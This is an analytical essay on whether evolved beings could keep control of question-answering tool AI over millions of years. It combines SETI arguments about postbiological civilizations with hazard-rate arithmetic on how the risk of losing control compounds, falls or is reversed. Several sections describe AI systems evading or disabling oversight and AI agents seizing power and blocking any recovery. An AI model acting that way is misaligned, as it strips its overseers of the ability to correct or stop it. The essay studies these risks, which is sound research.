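# Could biological beings keep control of tool AI for millions of years?

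## What biological control of tool AI means, and why millions of years matter

Tool AI is artificial intelligence that answers questions, runs calculations or produces designs on request, and leaves decisions and actions to its users. A civilization could perhaps build such tools that are smarter than any living mind, refuse to build anything that acts on its own, and keep governing itself for a century. Whether it could do so for millions of years is a harder question, because every century brings some chance that it loses control.

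The answer matters to AI safety researchers, who want to know whether keeping AI as a tool is stable or only postpones handing over control. It also matters to astronomers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). Any civilization they find will probably be much older than ours, and they want to know whether they should expect machines or living beings who own machines.

### Tools, agents and control

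If engineers ask a tool AI how to keep a valley from flooding, it gives them four dam designs with costs and does nothing more. The engineers choose one and build it. An AI agent given the goal of keeping the valley dry orders the concrete, opens the dam's gates and revises the plan when the rain comes early, without waiting for approval of each step. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an assessment with contributions from more than 100 experts, similarly defines an AI agent as a system that acts on its surroundings to pursue goals "with little to no human oversight".

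The distinction between tools and agents doesn't depend on intelligence, so a tool can be smarter than an agent. A system that plans a thousand steps still counts as a tool if it waits for a person's approval before each one, at least while the person reads what they are approving. People have long disagreed about whether competition would let anyone keep to tool AI.

Biological control means that evolved beings, or their biological descendants, make the decisions that determine what their AI systems do, and can reverse those decisions. The definition includes descendants because after a million years the beings in charge might well belong to a different species from the one that built the first computers. A copy of someone's mind running on a machine would not count as a biological descendant. Biological control need not be benign, so a tyrant with obedient AI tools would also have it.

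In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) say that people who write about losing control rarely define it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and say that it comes in levels and always belongs to somebody in particular. A civilization that lets machines balance its power grid has given up low-level control, but it may keep high-level control, such as deciding which AI systems exist and when to switch them off. For the long-run question, their definition is too broad in one respect, because it allows humanity to stay in control of the things it cares about without directly controlling any AI. Beings who live well under a benevolent AI guardian that they can't dismiss might meet this definition, but they don't have biological control.

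Bengio and colleagues define loss of control in two ways, both of which begin with AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control. In the main text, regaining control is then "either extremely costly or impossible"; in the glossary, there is "no clear path to regaining control". The difference is small over a few years but large over a million, because a civilization with that much time can regain control even when doing so is extremely costly. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its whole incident-response scheme on the distinction between costly and impossible. The glossary's definition fits the long run better, if "anyone" is narrowed to biological beings.

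People could lose control of AI in more than one way. In an active loss, AI systems evade or disable oversight. Bengio and colleagues think this requires the capability to undermine control, a propensity to use that capability, and a deployment that gives the system an opportunity through its access to the world and permission to act. Keeping AI as a tool mainly means letting its capability grow while withholding the access and permissions it would need to act. That policy does much less against a passive loss, in which people rely on AI for decisions until they can no longer oversee it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that people might deliberately release highly agentic systems, or that AI might gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence.

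In one hypothetical case, a species has cities on one planet and three of its moons, 300,000 years after building its first computer. Its astronomers find a comet that will hit the planet in eighty years. They ask their best machine, which is better at orbital mechanics than any living mind, for ways to deflect the comet, and it returns three plans. The cheapest uses a giant mirror that would dim the farmland of one moon for a decade, and the people there object. The assembly argues for two years, asks for a fourth plan, has a separately built machine check the orbit, and then chooses a plan. Crews fly the mission, and the machine neither launches anything nor follows up on its plans.

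After another 10,000 years, the machine still answers only on request. But the assembly has accepted its first recommendation every time for 3,000 years, and no member could follow the calculations or recognise a bad plan. Nobody has broken a rule, so the species is still formally in control. If control means that its members really make the decisions and could reverse them, they have probably lost it, too gradually for anyone to say when.

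### The post-biological universe

Several writers who have thought carefully about very old civilizations expect machines to run them. In *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, the historian of science Steven Dick (2003) argued that we may live in a postbiological universe, where most intelligent life has evolved beyond flesh and blood. His argument rests on what he calls the Intelligence Principle, the idea that keeping, improving and passing on knowledge and intelligence is the central force in the evolution of cultures, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". In his view, a society that could improve its intelligence but doesn't puts itself at risk. Genetic engineering might also raise intelligence, but the structure of the brain limits how far, so Dick expects most of the improvement to happen in machines.

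The rest of Dick's argument is about timing. He estimates that the oldest Sun-like stars formed about 12.5 billion years ago. If intelligence took five billion years to evolve, roughly as long as it did on Earth, the first minds could have appeared some 7.5 billion years ago, or four to five billion years ago in our own galaxy. Other astronomers he cites reach figures between 1.7 billion and 8 billion years. He thinks the biological phase lasts a few thousand years at most, and that a civilization that survives more than 1,000 years into its computer age has almost certainly made the transition. Dividing a thousand years by a billion gives his claim that only one civilization in a million is biological.

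The division is fine, but the figure of a thousand years is an assumption. Dick admits that there is no widely accepted theory of how cultures evolve and that he is extrapolating from current trends. He also considers that people might refuse on moral grounds to let machines replace them, but says those objections may weaken over the longer term.

A society can satisfy the Intelligence Principle by improving its AI tools every century. Machines end up in charge only if intelligent machines do not stay tools, which is a separate claim. MacGowan and Ordway, whom Dick quotes, made that claim in 1966, arguing that a biological society that develops highly intelligent automata must resign itself to domination. The only way they saw to avoid this was to keep the automata well below the society's own intellect, and to destroy them or clear their memories at regular intervals. The physicist Frank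 Tipler assumed the opposite, imagining self-reproducing probes, about as intelligent as humans, that colonize the galaxy under the control of a biological species.

Ćirković and Bradbury, in *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, adopt Dick's principle to work out where in the galaxy advanced civilizations would settle. They remark that it makes little difference to their analysis whether such civilizations are computers or have computers. That is reasonable for an analysis of heat and the efficiency of computation, but the distinction is central to the question of whether biological beings could keep control.

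The ages of planets give some indication of how old other civilizations might be. In *An Estimate of the Age Distribution of Terrestrial Planets in the Universe*, Charles Lineweaver calculated that the average Earth-like planet around a Sun-like star is 1.8 billion years older than Earth, give or take 0.9 billion, and that about three quarters of these planets are older than Earth. One system of Earth-size planets, described in *KOI-3158* (2015), is 11.2 billion years old, so when Earth formed it was already older than Earth is now. But the average depends on how far away one looks. In *Terrestrial planets across space and time* (2016), Erik Zackrisson and colleagues found a mean age of only 1.7 billion years for the whole observable universe, almost 3 billion less than Earth's, because light from distant galaxies shows them as they were long ago. The planets with long head starts on Earth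 are therefore the nearby ones.

An old planet may have only a young civilization, or none. But the astronomer Ben Zuckerman (2026) writes in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* that unless technological life is exceedingly rare, the typical technological civilization must be many millions of years old, and probably hundreds of millions. If they all died young, few would exist at any one time. A million years is about 200 times the length of recorded history, but it is short compared with these ages, and less than a thousandth of Lineweaver's average head start.

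The astrophysicists Martin Rees and Mario Livio argue in a Scientific American opinion article, *Most Aliens May Be Artificial Intelligence, Not Life as We Know It*, that the organic stage of intelligent life is probably short wherever it occurs. Chemistry and metabolism limit organic brains, which may already be near those limits, but electronic brains aren't limited in this way. Rees and Livio think inorganic intelligence may overtake humans in only one or two more centuries and might then keep evolving for billions of years. If so, anyone who detected an alien intelligence would be very unlikely to find it in its organic stage.

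Rees and Livio's argument is about ability. They go from machines surpassing us to machines taking control without arguing separately for that step. A species can own machines that out-think it in every field, as the comet-watchers do, and still make the decisions. The radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2025), in *Blink and you'll miss it*, is more careful about humanity. He writes that we might steer the technology or might find control elusive. Yet he too thinks it reasonable to assume that any existing extraterrestrials went through a comparable transition long ago.

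Zuckerman lists three possibilities for a technologically advanced world. AI might be "the helper of a biological species that retains control", biological and artificial beings might follow equal, parallel paths, or AI might take over and leave Darwinian biology insignificant. He doesn't estimate how likely each one is, and he gives the first a single line. Tool AI is the strictest version of this kind of helper. If Zuckerman is right about how long civilizations tend to have existed, a biological species with such a helper must typically have kept control for many millions of years.

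### The compounding argument

Unlike Dick's case, a simpler argument doesn't need a drive toward greater intelligence. Even a civilization that rejects the Intelligence Principle entirely and has no wish to hand over control would still have to keep it through every century for millions of years.

1. In any century, a civilization with powerful tool AI can lose control.
2. The chance of this never reaches zero.
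3. The loss is permanent.
4. The time is very long. A million years is 10,000 centuries.

Therefore the civilization will almost surely lose control at some point.

This is a narrower conclusion than Dick's. Chin and colleagues point out that if disruption is severe enough, people can lose control without any AI gaining it. AI systems that slipped out of control might wreck a civilization and then break down themselves, leaving a ruin with no AI in charge. An argument for a universe of machines must also assume that the systems survive and come to dominate.

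All four premises are open to dispute. Someone might argue that a civilization cannot lose control of a true tool, because a system that only answers questions has no means of escape. That objection depends largely on whether the assembly that approves every recommendation counts as having lost control.

The chance of losing control in a given century could stay above zero forever and still shrink from one century to the next. One might also deny that the chance must stay above zero, and hold that some technical or institutional arrangement could make loss of control impossible. Nor must a loss that looks permanent be so, since a civilization with no clear path back may still find one. It could then lose control and recover several times.

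The question also assumes that biological beings will survive for millions of years. A species that dies out 3,000 years into its computer age, with its tools still obedient, never lost control of them. Dick cites estimates that a comet or asteroid large enough to bring down civilization might strike about once every 300,000 years. He also cites the philosopher John Leslie, who gave civilization a 70 percent chance of lasting another five centuries and thought it could last for millions of years if it got that far.

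## How a constant risk compounds

The compounding argument assumes that the chance of losing control never reaches zero, but its conclusion depends heavily on how large that chance is. Over a million years, a risk of 1 percent per century makes lasting control practically impossible, while a risk of one in a million per century makes it very likely. For simplicity, this arithmetic assumes that the risk is the same in every century and that nobody ever regains lost control.

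### From one century to many

Let p be the per-century risk (a hazard rate), which is the chance that a civilization in control at the start of a century loses control during it. The chance of keeping control through that century is then 1 − p.

Suppose 10,000 civilizations each face a risk of 1 percent per century. After one century, about 9,900 are still in control. The next century's 1 percent applies to those 9,900 and not to the original 10,000, so 99 more lose control and 9,801 remain. After three centuries about 9,703 remain. Each century multiplies the number by 0.99, so the share left after n centuries is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times. For any p:

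chance of keeping control for n centuries = (1 − p)^n

The formula only requires p to be the same in every century. The centuries don't have to be independent of one another, because each century's p is already defined on the assumption that control has lasted up to that century.

There is a useful shortcut. If you take away 1 percent of something a hundred times over, 36.6 percent of it remains. Taking away 0.1 percent a thousand times leaves 36.77 percent, and taking away 0.01 percent ten thousand times leaves 36.79 percent. The remainder settles at 1/e, where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. In all three cases p times n equals 1. When p times n equals 2, the same shrinkage happens twice, which leaves 1/e of 1/e, or 13.5 percent. In general, when p is small:

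(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

The shortcut works because the natural logarithm of 1 − p is −p − p²/2 − …, and for small p only the first term matters much. At 1 percent per century for a million years, the shortcut gives a 4 in 10^44 chance of keeping control and the exact formula gives 2 in 10^44, a difference too small to matter.

To a good approximation, risks add up over time, and the total determines the chance of keeping control. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies this to an irreversible loss of human control over AI. A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, so the chance of losing control within the year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent.

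### Ten thousand, a million and a billion years

The table gives the chance that biological beings are still in control after three lengths of time. It also gives the control half-life, the time it takes for that chance to fall to one half.

| Risk per century | Half-life | 10,000 years | 1 million years | 1 billion years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6,900 years | 37% | 2 in 10^44 | 9 in 10^43,649 |
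| 0.1% | 69,000 years | 90% | 1 in 22,000 | 8 in 10^4,346 |
| 0.01% | 693,000 years | 99% | 37% | 5 in 10^435 |
| One in a million | 69 million years | 99.99% | 99% | 1 in 22,000 |

Several numbers appear twice because the chance depends only on the product of p and n. A risk a hundred times smaller gives the same chance over a period a hundred times longer.

At a constant 1 percent risk per century, the chance of keeping control for a million years is about 2 in 10^44. Even if a trillion trillion civilizations each tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 2 in 10^20. A permanent risk of 1 percent per century is therefore a stronger assumption than it sounds. In the forum discussion *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, a commenter objected to a similar assumption in a model of human extinction, which had a lasting risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, or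 almost exactly 1 percent per century. The commenter said this basically amounts to assuming that long-lived advanced civilizations are impossible. Likewise, assuming a permanent 1 percent risk of losing control of AI basically amounts to assuming that control won't last a million years.

The unit of time can also easily mislead readers. The Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent per year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that this leaves less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years. At 0.1 percent per century, the chance would take a million years to fall that low. One proposal that Gan examines uses a shorter unit, capping the existential risk from each leading AI company at, for example, 1 percent per month. Gan's scenario allows at most 30 months of development, but a civilization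 that ran a 1 percent risk every month for a century would have about a 6 in a million chance of surviving.

A constant risk is also "memoryless", meaning past success has no effect on the chance of failing next. Ord (2025) explains the idea in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, which asks why AI agents fail more often on longer tasks. With a constant risk, the half-life is the median time remaining until failure, however long things have gone well. Suppose the species that found the comet, 300,000 years after building its first computer, has faced a 0.1 percent risk of losing control each century. At the start, it had about a 5 percent chance of keeping control for that long. Now that it has done so, its chance of keeping control for another 300,000 years is still about 5 percent.

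The average time in control is longer than the half-life because a few civilizations last much longer than the rest. NIST's *Exponential*, a page in the US standards agency's reliability handbook, gives the average as 1 divided by the risk. At a risk of 1 percent per century, the average is 10,000 years and the half-life is 6,900. The handbook recommends the constant-rate model for the long middle part of a product's life, when early defects and wear aren't a concern. Civilizations may not have such a period, and the results can be very different if the risk falls over time or its size is unknown.

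### How low the risk has to be

A constant risk p per century gives an even chance of lasting n centuries when (1 − p)^n equals one half. Solving for p gives 1 − (1/2)^(1/n), which is very close to 0.693/n because 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2.

To have an even chance of keeping control of tool AI for a million years, or 10,000 centuries, a civilization needs a constant risk of losing control of about 7 in 100,000 per century. For a billion years, the risk has to be about 7 in 100 million per century.

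Most people would want better than even odds. Ord calculates that a process with a constant risk has a 90 percent chance of lasting about a seventh of its half-life, and a 99 percent chance of lasting about a seventieth. To be 99 percent sure of lasting a million years, a civilization therefore needs a half-life of about 70 million years, or a risk of roughly one in a million per century.

Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, calculates that for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of surviving a billion years, the risk of extinction must be no higher than 1.6 in a million per century, though the formula gives about 1.8. He uses this to argue that a seemingly tiny gain in the chance of surviving a very long time can require an enormous cut in the risk per century. Many of the writers he criticises put the present risk at 15 to 20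 percent per century, about 100,000 times that limit.

Rates this low occur in nature. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* cites a study of fossil foraminifera, tiny sea creatures with shells. Species that had already lasted a million years were going extinct at a rate of 0.08 per million years, or about 8 in a million per century. That is well below the 7 in 100,000 per century that gives an even chance of lasting a million years. But keeping control of AI is harder than surviving as a species of plankton, which only has to keep reproducing, because a civilization would have to supervise systems more intelligent than itself. It is also unclear whether anyone could show that a civilization's safeguards were that reliable.

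### The control half-life

A century is an arbitrary unit, and control might be at risk mainly on particular occasions, such as when a civilization switches on a more powerful system. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) instead count each time a civilization uses trusted, weaker AI systems to oversee a stronger one. They write p_c for the chance that one such attempt ends with the AI escaping human control, and call it the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton. According to an apocryphal story, Compton helped estimate the chance that the first nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere.

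They then suppose that attempts come at regular intervals of length τ (tau), and that a single failure means permanent loss of control. The chance of still being in control after a time t is:

P(t) = (1 − p_c)^(t/τ)

Here t/τ is just the number of attempts made so far, so this is the earlier formula with attempts in place of centuries. Setting P(t) to one half gives the control half-life:

t_half = τ × log(1/2) / log(1 − p_c)

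If each attempt has a small chance of failure p_c and the time between attempts is τ, the half-life is about 0.693 × τ/p_c. With a 1 percent chance of failure and one attempt per century, the half-life is 6,900 years. With one attempt per decade it is 690 years, and with one per thousand years it is 69,000.

A civilization can therefore lengthen its half-life by making attempts safer or less frequent. Making attempts half as often doubles the half-life. Halving the chance of failure does slightly better. For example, going from 10 percent to 5 percent multiplies the half-life by 2.05. Engels and colleagues call τ the "risk frequency" and suggest that wise policy could reduce it substantially. But τ is the interval between attempts, so policy should lengthen it to make attempts less frequent.

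Nobody knows p_c. Engels and colleagues report that the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers it negligible, that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, puts it at 10 to 20 percent, and that Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is high enough to make loss of control the default outcome. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists the programme of Engels and colleagues among the promising ways to assess the risk of losing control. If Amodei's range applied to every attempt, and attempts came once a century, the half-life would be between 310 and 660 years. At 10 percent, a civilization that wanted a half-life of a million years could make only one attempt every 150,000 years. Even at 1 percent it would have to wait 14,500 years between attempts, so attempts would have to be far safer as well as rarer.

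Spacing out the attempts also helps only if it means making fewer of them. Suppose a civilization needs 20 advances to reach the AI it wants, each with a 1 percent chance of disaster. Its chance of getting through all 20 is 82 percent whether it takes 20 years or 20,000. This is step risk, which comes with each advance to a new capability. State risk builds up with time spent in a condition, such as having a powerful system running. Gan points out that slowing down leaves the total step risk unchanged and adds to the state risk, because the same advances take longer. A civilization that stops advancing faces no more step risk, but its state risk continues for as long as it keeps its machines.

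How many attempts a civilization is making can also be unclear. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, mention that OpenAI reported running about 10,000 AI agents at once on a single mathematics problem in September 2026. If each agent were an independent chance of losing control, that one project would involve as many chances as a million years with one attempt per century. But Lo and Zhao also note that systems with the same model weights and infrastructure can fail together. If all the copies would fail in exactly the same circumstances, the 10,000 agents count as only one trial. The real number of independent trials is probably somewhere in between.

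### Several causes, one risk budget

A civilization could lose control through an accident, through pressure to turn its tools into agents, through changes in the controllers themselves, or through the defection of a faction. To keep control for a century, it has to avoid all four. If the causes are independent, the chance of doing so is:

(1 − a)(1 − b)(1 − c)(1 − d)

Multiplied out, this is 1 − (a + b + c + d) plus products such as ab, which are tiny when the risks are small. So the total risk is roughly the sum of the separate risks. Engineers use the same reasoning for a machine that can break in several ways. NIST's *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"?* gives the two main assumptions, that the causes are independent and that the first failure brings down the whole system.

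The thresholds for a million and a billion years therefore apply to the combined risk from all the causes. For an even chance of lasting a million years, the total risk has to stay below about 7 in 100,000 per century. If the four causes contributed equally, the limit for each would be less than 2 in 100,000 per century.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the pressure to build agents carries a risk of 0.7 percent per century, accidents 0.2 percent, defection by a faction 0.08 percent, and changes in the controllers 0.02 percent. The next table shows what happens if the civilization eliminates the causes one at a time, starting with the largest.

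| Causes remaining | Total risk per century | Half-life | Chance of a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | just under 1% | 6,900 years | 3 in 10^44 |
| Accidents, factions, changes in the controllers | 0.3% | 23,000 years | 1 in 11 trillion |
| Factions, changes in the controllers | 0.1% | 69,000 years | 1 in 22,000 |
| Changes in the controllers | 0.02% | 350,000 years | 14% |

Completely eliminating the largest cause would be an extraordinary achievement, but it would only slightly more than triple the half-life, because the other three causes would remain. Even the smallest cause, which contributed a fiftieth of the original risk, carries about three times the total risk that would allow an even chance of keeping control for a million years.

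How much each step gains depends on the order. Eliminating the smallest cause first adds only about 140 years to the civilization's half-life, but eliminating it after dealing with agents and accidents adds about 17,000 years. Thorstad makes a similar point about human extinction, showing that a given cut in biological risk is worth much less when other risks are high. A civilization planning for a million years has to deal with all its risks, including small ones that it could reasonably ignore if it were planning for only a few thousand years.

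The causes might not be independent. An accident could give a faction its opportunity, or a change in values could weaken resistance to building agents. But if 0.7 percent is the chance of losing control through pressure to build agents, and each of the other figures is the chance of losing control through its own cause, the total must be between 0.7 percent, the largest figure, and 1 percent, the sum of them all. Overlap between the causes could therefore lengthen the half-life from 6,900 years to at most 9,900.

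## When the risk falls, is uncertain, or can be reversed

The arithmetic so far assumes that the risk never changes, that we know how large it is, and that nobody regains control after losing it. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the chance of being in control after a million years can rise from practically zero to 10 percent, or even 90 percent.

### Falling risk

Suppose a civilization has a 1 percent risk of losing control in its first century with powerful tool AI, and the risk halves every century after that, to 0.5 percent, 0.25 percent and so on. The risk never reaches zero, but the risks of all the centuries add up to only 2 percent, so the civilization has about a 98 percent chance of keeping control forever.

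All four premises of the compounding argument are true of this civilization, but the conclusion is false. The argument therefore needs a stronger premise than that the risk stays above zero.

The exact condition is simple. Write p₁ for the risk in the first century, p₂ for the risk in the second, and so on, each of them below 1. The chance of keeping control forever is the product

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

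and this is greater than zero exactly when the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite.

The chance of lasting a century with risk p is 1 − p, which is never larger than e^(−p). The chance of lasting n centuries is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the first n risks. If that sum grows without limit, the chance shrinks to zero.

If the sum is finite, there is some century after which the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of several things happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so a civilization still in control after that century has a better than even chance of keeping control forever. It has to get through only a finite number of centuries to reach that point, and it has some chance of getting through each one. Multiplying those chances gives a chance above zero of getting that far.

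In *Existential Risk and Growth*, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) apply a continuous version of this condition to existential catastrophe, by which they mean human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare. Humanity can survive indefinitely only if the area under the curve of risk over time is finite. They say this roughly means that the world has to be on track to keep getting safer.

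Even a risk that falls forever can make loss of control certain if it falls too slowly. Suppose the risk is 1 percent in the first century, 1/2 percent in the second, 1/3 percent in the third, and 1/t percent in century t. Centuries 2 and 3 together add more than half a percent, and so do centuries 4 to 7, 8 to 15, and every later group twice as long as the one before. The sum is therefore infinite, and this civilization is certain to lose control eventually.

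Losing control will probably take a very long time, however. After a million years the risks add up to 9.8 percent, and the chance of still being in control is about 91 percent. After a billion years it is 85 percent. The control half-life is about 7 × 10^31 years, far longer than the age of the universe.

A finite sum can be much worse than this. If the risk starts at 10 percent per century and each century's risk is 1 percent smaller than the last (10 percent, 9.9 percent, 9.801 percent), the sum is finite, but the chance of keeping control forever is only about 1 in 29,000. Nearly all of the danger comes in the first 50,000 years. The chance of keeping control for a million years depends on how large the sum has become by then, whether or not it stays finite forever.

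Risks proportional to 1/t also follow from Lindy's law, the observation that the longer a technology has been around, the longer it will probably last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) applies the law to detectable signs of alien technology, assuming that their expected remaining life is always a fixed multiple a of their age. The risk at age t is then (1 + 1/a)/t. This is more than 1/t for any a, so it is over a hundred times the risk in the 1/t percent example. Even under Lindy's law, then, a civilization that had kept control for 10,000 years would have less than a 1 in 100 chance of reaching a million. If its expected remaining time equalled its age, the chance would be 1 in 10,000.

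### Uncertain risk

Nobody knows the risk per century, so any estimate has to cover several possible rates. Suppose you think there is a 90 percent chance that the risk is a constant 1 percent per century, and a 10 percent chance that it is a constant one in a million per century.

It is tempting to average the two rates, which gives 0.9 percent per century and a chance of about 5 in 10^40 of lasting a million years. But you should average the two chances of lasting a million years:

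0.9 × (2 in 10^44) + 0.1 × 0.99 ≈ 0.099

The civilization will almost certainly fail if the risk is 1 percent and almost certainly succeed if it is one in a million. With 10 percent confidence in the lower risk, the overall chance of success is therefore about 10 percent.

Averaging the rates would be right if the civilization drew a new rate at random each century, because then every civilization would get a mixture of good and bad centuries. It is wrong when the rate persists, because a civilization that starts with a low rate keeps it and doesn't have to draw a low rate again in each of the 10,000 centuries.

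Weitzman (1998) showed the same thing for interest rates in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*. At an interest rate r, a dollar paid t years from now is worth e^(−rt) dollars today, which has the same form as the chance of surviving t years at a constant risk r. If economists don't know which interest rate will apply in the distant future, they should average the factors e^(−rt), not the rates. The single rate that would give the same answer falls towards the lowest possible rate as t grows.

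His proof shows why. The effective rate at time t is an average of the possible rates, with each rate r weighted by its probability times e^(−rt). This factor shrinks faster for higher rates, so they soon lose almost all their weight. In the control example, the effective risk falls from 0.9 percent per century to almost exactly one in a million.

The high rate therefore hardly affects the million-year answer. Raising it from 1 percent to 10 or 50 percent would still leave the answer at about 10 percent. The answer depends mainly on how confident we are that the rate is below roughly 7 in 100,000 per century, the level that gives even odds of lasting a million years.

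Spreading confidence over many possible rates gives a less extreme result. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* describes a result from Sozou's work on why people and animals discount future rewards. If higher rates are exponentially less likely, the chance of lasting a time n is 1/(1 + kn), where k is the average rate. With an average of 1 percent per century, the chance of lasting a million years is 1 in 101. If every risk from 0 to 100 percent per century is equally likely, the chance is about 1 in 10,000.

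### Who is left among the old

The same sum can describe a population. Suppose a million civilizations build powerful tool AI. Of these, 900,000 have a permanent risk of 1 percent per century, perhaps because their institutions are careless, and the other 100,000 have a permanent risk of one in a million per century. The table shows what happens to them.

| Time since building powerful AI | Civilizations still in control | Share of these with the low risk | Average risk in the next century |
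|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 10,000 years | 429,000 | 23% | 0.77% |
| 50,000 years | 106,000 | 94% | 0.06% |
| 100,000 years | 99,900 | 99.96% | 0.0005% |
| 1 million years | 99,000 | practically 100% | 0.0001% |

The average risk falls about 9,000-fold because the careless civilizations drop out, although no individual civilization becomes safer. Demographers have known about this effect for decades. *An Exact Poisson Mixture Representation of Siler Remaining Life Expectancy* (2026) credits Vaupel and Yashin with showing in 1985 that a mixture of constant individual risks produces a falling risk for the population. It uses the idea to explain why the death rate falls during childhood, imagining that each child carries a number of clocks, any of which can go off and cause death. Children with more clocks tend to die sooner, so the survivors have fewer on average. *A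 stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) applies the same mathematics to how long search engine queries stay popular.

If an astronomer found that very old civilizations hardly ever lose control of their AI, that wouldn't show that control gets easier with practice. Some civilizations may have been well organised from the beginning, and the others may no longer exist.

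In the table, 99,000 of the original million civilizations are still under biological control after a million years. Even if AI had taken over and survived in all the others, about one in ten civilizations of that age would be biological, whereas Steven Dick claims that only one in a million is. His figure could be right at that age only if civilizations with a very low risk were about as rare as one in a million to begin with.

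Being unsure of a single rate differs in one respect from having a population with different rates. If the risk depends on facts that are the same everywhere, such as whether minds can ever reliably supervise better minds, all civilizations might share one rate. With 10 percent confidence in the low rate, there is then a 10 percent chance that nearly all million-year-old civilizations are still in control, and a 90 percent chance that none are. The expected number is the same as in the table, but an astronomer could learn from one civilization nearly everything about whether the others are in control.

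A civilization can also learn about its risk from its own history. Unless the risk is already known and constant, 300,000 years of success are evidence that it is low. If the species that found the comet started out 90 percent sure that its risk was 1 percent per century, it should now put the probability of that at less than one in a trillion. This inference works only if the risk hasn't changed and the species can tell that it is still in control. An assembly that has approved every recommendation for 3,000 years might count those years as success even though it was not in control.

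### Losing control and regaining it

The compounding argument also assumes that a loss of control is permanent. Suppose instead that a civilization in control has a chance p of losing it each century, and one that has lost control has a chance r of regaining it. Take a large number of such civilizations, and let x be the share in control. In a typical century a share xp of them lose control and a share (1 − x)r regain it. The share in control stops changing when these are equal:

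xp = (1 − x)r, which gives x = r/(p + r)

This is also the fraction of time that a single civilization spends in control over the very long run.

If p is 1 percent and r is 0.1 percent, a civilization keeps control for 10,000 years on average and then spends an average of 100,000 years without it. In the long run it is in control 1/11 of the time, or 9 percent. If it starts in control, its chance of being in control is 39 percent after 10,000 years and 9 percent after 100,000, a million or a billion years. Even if recovery took ten million years on average, the chance after a million years would be about 1 in 1,000.

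These figures describe who is in charge on a given date. The chance of a million years of unbroken control is still practically zero. Over that time, the civilization in the example would typically lose and regain control about nine times. These interruptions may not matter to an astronomer who wants to know whether an old civilization is run by machines, but they would matter to the many generations who live through one.

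Some losses could be final, most obviously if the biological species dies out while machines are in charge. Suppose one loss in ten is final and the rest are recoverable, as before. The chance of being in control after a million years then falls from 9 percent to about 3 percent, and the chance after ten million years is about 1 in 110,000. Over very long periods the finite-sum condition applies only to final losses, because they accumulate while recoverable losses just interrupt control for a time.

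The chance of recovery depends on how the civilization lost control. If its members stopped understanding their machines' advice, as the assembly did, nothing actively prevents them from learning again, and the machines would presumably teach them if asked. If the AI systems wrecked the civilization and then broke down, survivors could rebuild, although they would face the same risks again. In both cases, a recovery rate of 0.1 percent per century seems, if anything, too low.

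A deliberate takeover by AI agents is different because the agents would have good reason to prevent a recovery and would probably be more intelligent than the beings attempting one. Over a very long time, rebels would have more chances to succeed, but the agents would also have time to make their rule more secure. If their risk of losing power fell quickly enough to meet the finite-sum condition, their rule could also last forever.

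The machines might also give control back voluntarily. However, *Against the Empire* (2008) argues that the transition to postbiological life removes most, if not all, biological motivations. Machines without those motivations, or machines descended from biological beings, would have little desire to become biological. The paper also questions whether postbiological civilizations must keep spreading. If they don't, biological beings could keep control of other worlds, or perhaps regain it there.

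In *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018), the astronomer Milan Ćirković doubts that postbiological evolution is a final stage. He argues that in a broad range of scenarios the trend would partly reverse, and postbiological civilizations would reintegrate with the living universe until nobody could tell the products of their culture from the natural environment. He calls the available ideas about this radical speculations. If he is right, an argument that machines will rule forever is too confident. But a machine civilization could merge with nature, and even look biological from a distance, without evolved beings regaining control of any decisions, so his argument supports only a small increase in the recovery rate.

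### The time of perils

So far the falling risks have been assumptions. The best-known argument for expecting a real fall is about existential risk in general. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that humanity has a one in six chance of existential catastrophe within about a century. But he thinks humanity could reach existential security, a state in which the risk is low and stays low. Carl Sagan called the period before then the time of perils, when a species has the technology to destroy itself and either learns to limit that power or dies out.

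For biological beings to keep control of AI for a million years, a time of perils would have to be short and the risk afterwards very low. Suppose the risk of losing control is 1 percent per century for ten centuries, then drops to one in a million per century. The chance of keeping control for a million years is then about 90 percent. It falls to 36 percent if the time of perils lasts 100 centuries, and to 0.65 percent if it lasts 500. If it lasts ten centuries but the later risk is 0.1 percent per century, the chance is about 1 in 24,000.

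Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, doubts that anyone has good grounds for expecting such a drop. On the usual account, technology causes the risk and is advancing rapidly, so it is unclear why the risk would fall. He complains that people are often quick to produce a model with falling risk and assign it a probability, though "assignments of probability are not arguments".

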